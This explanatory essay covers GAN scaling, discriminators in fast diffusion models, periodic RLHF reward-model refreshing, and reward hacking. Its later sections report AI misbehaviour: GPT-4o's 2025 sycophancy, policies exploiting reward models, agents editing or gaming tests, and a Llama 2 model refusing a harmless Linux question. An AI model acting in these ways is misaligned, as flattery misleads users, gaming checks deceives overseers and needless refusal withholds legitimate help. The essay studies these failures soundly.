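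In 2018, BigGAN produced the most impressive images of any GAN. Four years later, the best-known image generators were autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, and diffusion models. The usual explanation is that GANs were too unstable to train on large, varied datasets. Dhariwal and Nichol gave this reason in a 2021 paper on diffusion models. The computer scientist Tom Goldstein blamed the minimax game itself, and noted that researchers took three years to find stable methods even for ImageNet.

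Gwern Branwen disputed this account in late 2022, in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*. Branwen argued that the evidence for instability came mostly from old architectures and small datasets, and that BigGAN became more stable when its developers switched to a dataset of 300 million images. Nobody had published a scaling law for GANs (a formula for how quality improves with computation), so there was no proof that they scaled worse than diffusion models. Branwen asked other researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had failed and received none. BigGAN's first author said that he had simply moved on to other research. Branwen concluded that GANs had become less popular largely because of accident and fashion.

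Branwen also had some direct evidence. In 2020 Tensorfork, a volunteer group that included Branwen, trained StyleGAN2 and BigGAN on about 110 million images from several combined datasets. Both trained stably, but StyleGAN2 produced little more than suggestive blobs, and the BigGAN run had a software bug and stopped far from convergence. BigGAN's collapse on ImageNet came late in training, so the unfinished run doesn't rule out a later collapse. The lack of reported failures is also weak evidence, because developers often don't publish failed runs. Branwen calls the usual explanation "unproven, and false", but the evidence supports "unproven" better than "false".

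### Transformer GANs at several sizes

Hyun and colleagues have since tested scaling more systematically. They trained transformer GANs of four sizes on ImageNet, the largest with 602 million parameters, and found two problems.

The first problem was that the generator's early layers did almost nothing, and removing one barely changed the images. Hyun and colleagues fixed this by having intermediate layers produce images too, and passing those to the discriminator with added noise. Images from the earliest layers get the most noise, which hides their details, so those layers have to learn the overall structure.

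The second problem was that a model diverged when trained with the learning rate used for the next smaller model. In a wider network, each layer adds up more inputs, so an update with the same learning rate changes the output more. The fix is to make the learning rate inversely proportional to the width, so a network twice as wide uses half the rate.

With both fixes, larger models did better throughout training. The FID (lower is better) followed a power law in total training computation $C$:

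$$\mathrm{FID} \approx 3.52\times10^5\; C^{-0.456}$$

Ten times the computation therefore cuts the FID by about 65%. This is the kind of scaling law that Branwen said was missing, although it covers only one dataset of about 1.3 million images.

GANs can scale, but, as the usual explanation holds, they need more careful tuning than diffusion transformers, which have scaled with the same settings at every size. Hyun and colleagues' best model reached an FID of 2.18 in one pass through the generator, compared with 3.43 for the best one-step diffusion or flow model in their comparison. The best multi-step model reached 1.35, but it needed 250 steps.

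### Discriminators that speed up diffusion models

Discriminators remain in commercial use largely because diffusion is slow. A diffusion model may run its network dozens of times to make one image. Developers can train a faster student model that needs only one to four runs, and a discriminator helps keep the student's images sharp. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), one common method combines a discriminator with guidance from the slow model, and another trains the student in a compressed image space on images that the slow model generated. The fast image model FLUX Schnell reportedly uses the second method, but its developers haven't fully disclosed how they trained it.

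ByteDance describes more of its process in *Seedream 4.0* (2025). It tuned this image model with RLHF and other methods, then made it faster in two adversarial stages, the second with a trainable discriminator built on a diffusion model. Seedream 4.0 can make an image about 2,000 pixels wide in as little as 1.4 seconds, though lower-precision arithmetic and other shortcuts also contribute to that speed. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) reports a similar adversarial stage for fast video models. Its developers add random noise to images before the discriminator scores them, and say this made the $R_1$ slope penalty unnecessary.

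These students resemble RLHF policies more than the original GAN generators do, because they start as capable pretrained models. Unlike most RLHF policies, they train against a critic that keeps updating, using labels that need no human annotation. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) reports that this training can still fail if part of the critic stays fixed. Its critic passes each image through a frozen vision model, mixes the resulting features at random, and scores the mixture with small trainable networks. Earlier discriminators of this type set the random mixing once and kept it. When Li and colleagues did the same, the images improved quickly at first, then fluctuated and slowly got worse. Data augmentation didn't help much.

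Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that any random mixing amplifies some features far more than others. The critic barely responds to faults in the weakly amplified features, so the generator has little pressure to correct them. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to separate real from generated images using the mixed features. The classifiers did worse with the mixing used to train the generator than with a newly drawn one, which suggests that the remaining faults were concentrated where the critic was least sensitive. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline. The final one-step student had an FID of 11.03, a better score than the multi-step model it started from.

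Fast generation doesn't require a discriminator. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the earlier Liu papers) describes a four-step image model trained without a discriminator or a reward model, and reports sharper images than a leading alternative.

### Refreshing reward models between versions

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) criticized the common practice of treating a rising reward as proof that the policy is improving. They pointed to faults in released models, such as a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

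Some developers retrained their reward models between versions. In work that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, Anthropic regularly updated its models with new human feedback, and Meta trained its Llama chat models in successive rounds. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) calls this periodic RLHF. In its version, each round restarts from the original reward model and policy and trains both on all the comparisons collected so far. The paper cites Bai and colleagues' finding that periodic updates improve performance. It adds that shorter periods help more, but that the extra rounds of training soon become prohibitive.

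Meta gives the fullest recent account. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks. For each version, Meta collected conversations with the latest model, had annotators compare responses, trained new reward models and trained a new chat model. The main reward models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. To keep them from learning to reward superficial features, Meta filtered out comparisons based on differences in length or number of emojis.

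Meta tested each new version for a week on a random group of users, with a control group on the old version. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the product) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used it when they did). These tests are better evidence than most developer reports offer, but each version had new data and often other changes to training, so they don't isolate the effect of a new reward model. Engagement is also a questionable measure of quality, since people may spend more time with a model that flatters them.

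Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its responses above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy into responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Refreshing the reward model for each version evidently didn't prevent overoptimization within a version, because the policy still trained against a fixed reward model until the next cycle.

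Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and raised engagement again, but one failure and three successes are weak evidence for an exact threshold. Lambert describes a related check that Anthropic has used. Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized the policy against one model, and scored the policy with both. Like an ensemble, this check can't reveal a bias that the labelers share.

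Other developers still use a reward model that someone else trained and froze. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a language model trained with RLHF against a publicly available 8-billion-parameter reward model and a length penalty. The developers used the prompts from a human preference dataset but not its preference labels. They released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

Frequently retraining a policy is also different from refreshing its critic. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. Its developers have retrained it weekly for more than five months, each time starting from the previous week's version. They found by inspection that the policy had exploited its reward function in two ways, one of which relied on hedging. They fixed this by changing the reward formula to include a separate factor for each exploit.

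### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

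OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

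Lambert puts more weight on the ratings and says that this new signal overpowered the primary rewards. He suspects that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to improve. This is plausible, but OpenAI's account doesn't report training the same update without the ratings signal, which would test the idea.

OpenAI's standard tests before the release found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

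The policy may have exploited an error in a learned critic, but if users really do give more thumbs-ups to answers that agree with them, an accurate model of the ratings could have caused the same failure. The user test couldn't reveal the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval. Meta was more cautious with such signals. It found them noisy even after heavy filtering, and in the end used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select examples for supervised training.

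OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and let some users try updates early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to refine its training techniques, but neither post describes a new way of training or updating the reward model.

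### Learned critics and programmed tests

Developers now train language models with verifiers, such as tests that check code, as well as with reward models, and much of the recent discussion of reward hacking concerns verifiers. Lambert describes models that exploit the tests or the software that runs them instead of solving the task. News coverage in 2026 has often treated cheating on tests by agents as the same problem as reward model exploitation.

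A programmed test, like a reward model, is a fixed score that training can exploit, but it isn't learned from data. Its errors are cases that its programmer failed to check or files that the model shouldn't have been able to edit. Neither more human comparisons nor a limit on the critic's slope can correct such errors. The programmer has to repair the test or restrict access to it. Cheating on tests is therefore good evidence that policies exploit flawed scores, but it doesn't show how quickly a policy would find errors in a reward model, or whether a remedy from GANs would help.

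The boundary depends on what produces the score, whatever the developers call it. A language model that grades essays against written criteria is a learned critic, even if it outputs only pass or fail.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reinforcement learning for language models has moved from preference reward models to checkable rewards, which withstand much longer optimization. This is their impression of the field, and they give no figures from developers. Some model reports are consistent with it. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model that operates computers, the developers refresh the training tasks before each new run by trying every task eight times with the current model and keeping those that it solves at least once but not every time.

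Learned critics remain important where no program can check the answer. Baldo and colleagues studied clinical counseling and creative writing, where training on a reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. In their method, a language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model then applies the penalties to every response. The penalties let them train longer and get better final results, even when they had also retrained the reward model on those bad habits.

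Large developers usually combine several kinds of reward. OpenAI's 2025 account mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published guidelines and whether users like the answers. It says the relative weights shape the model's behavior but doesn't give them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training depended on learned critics.
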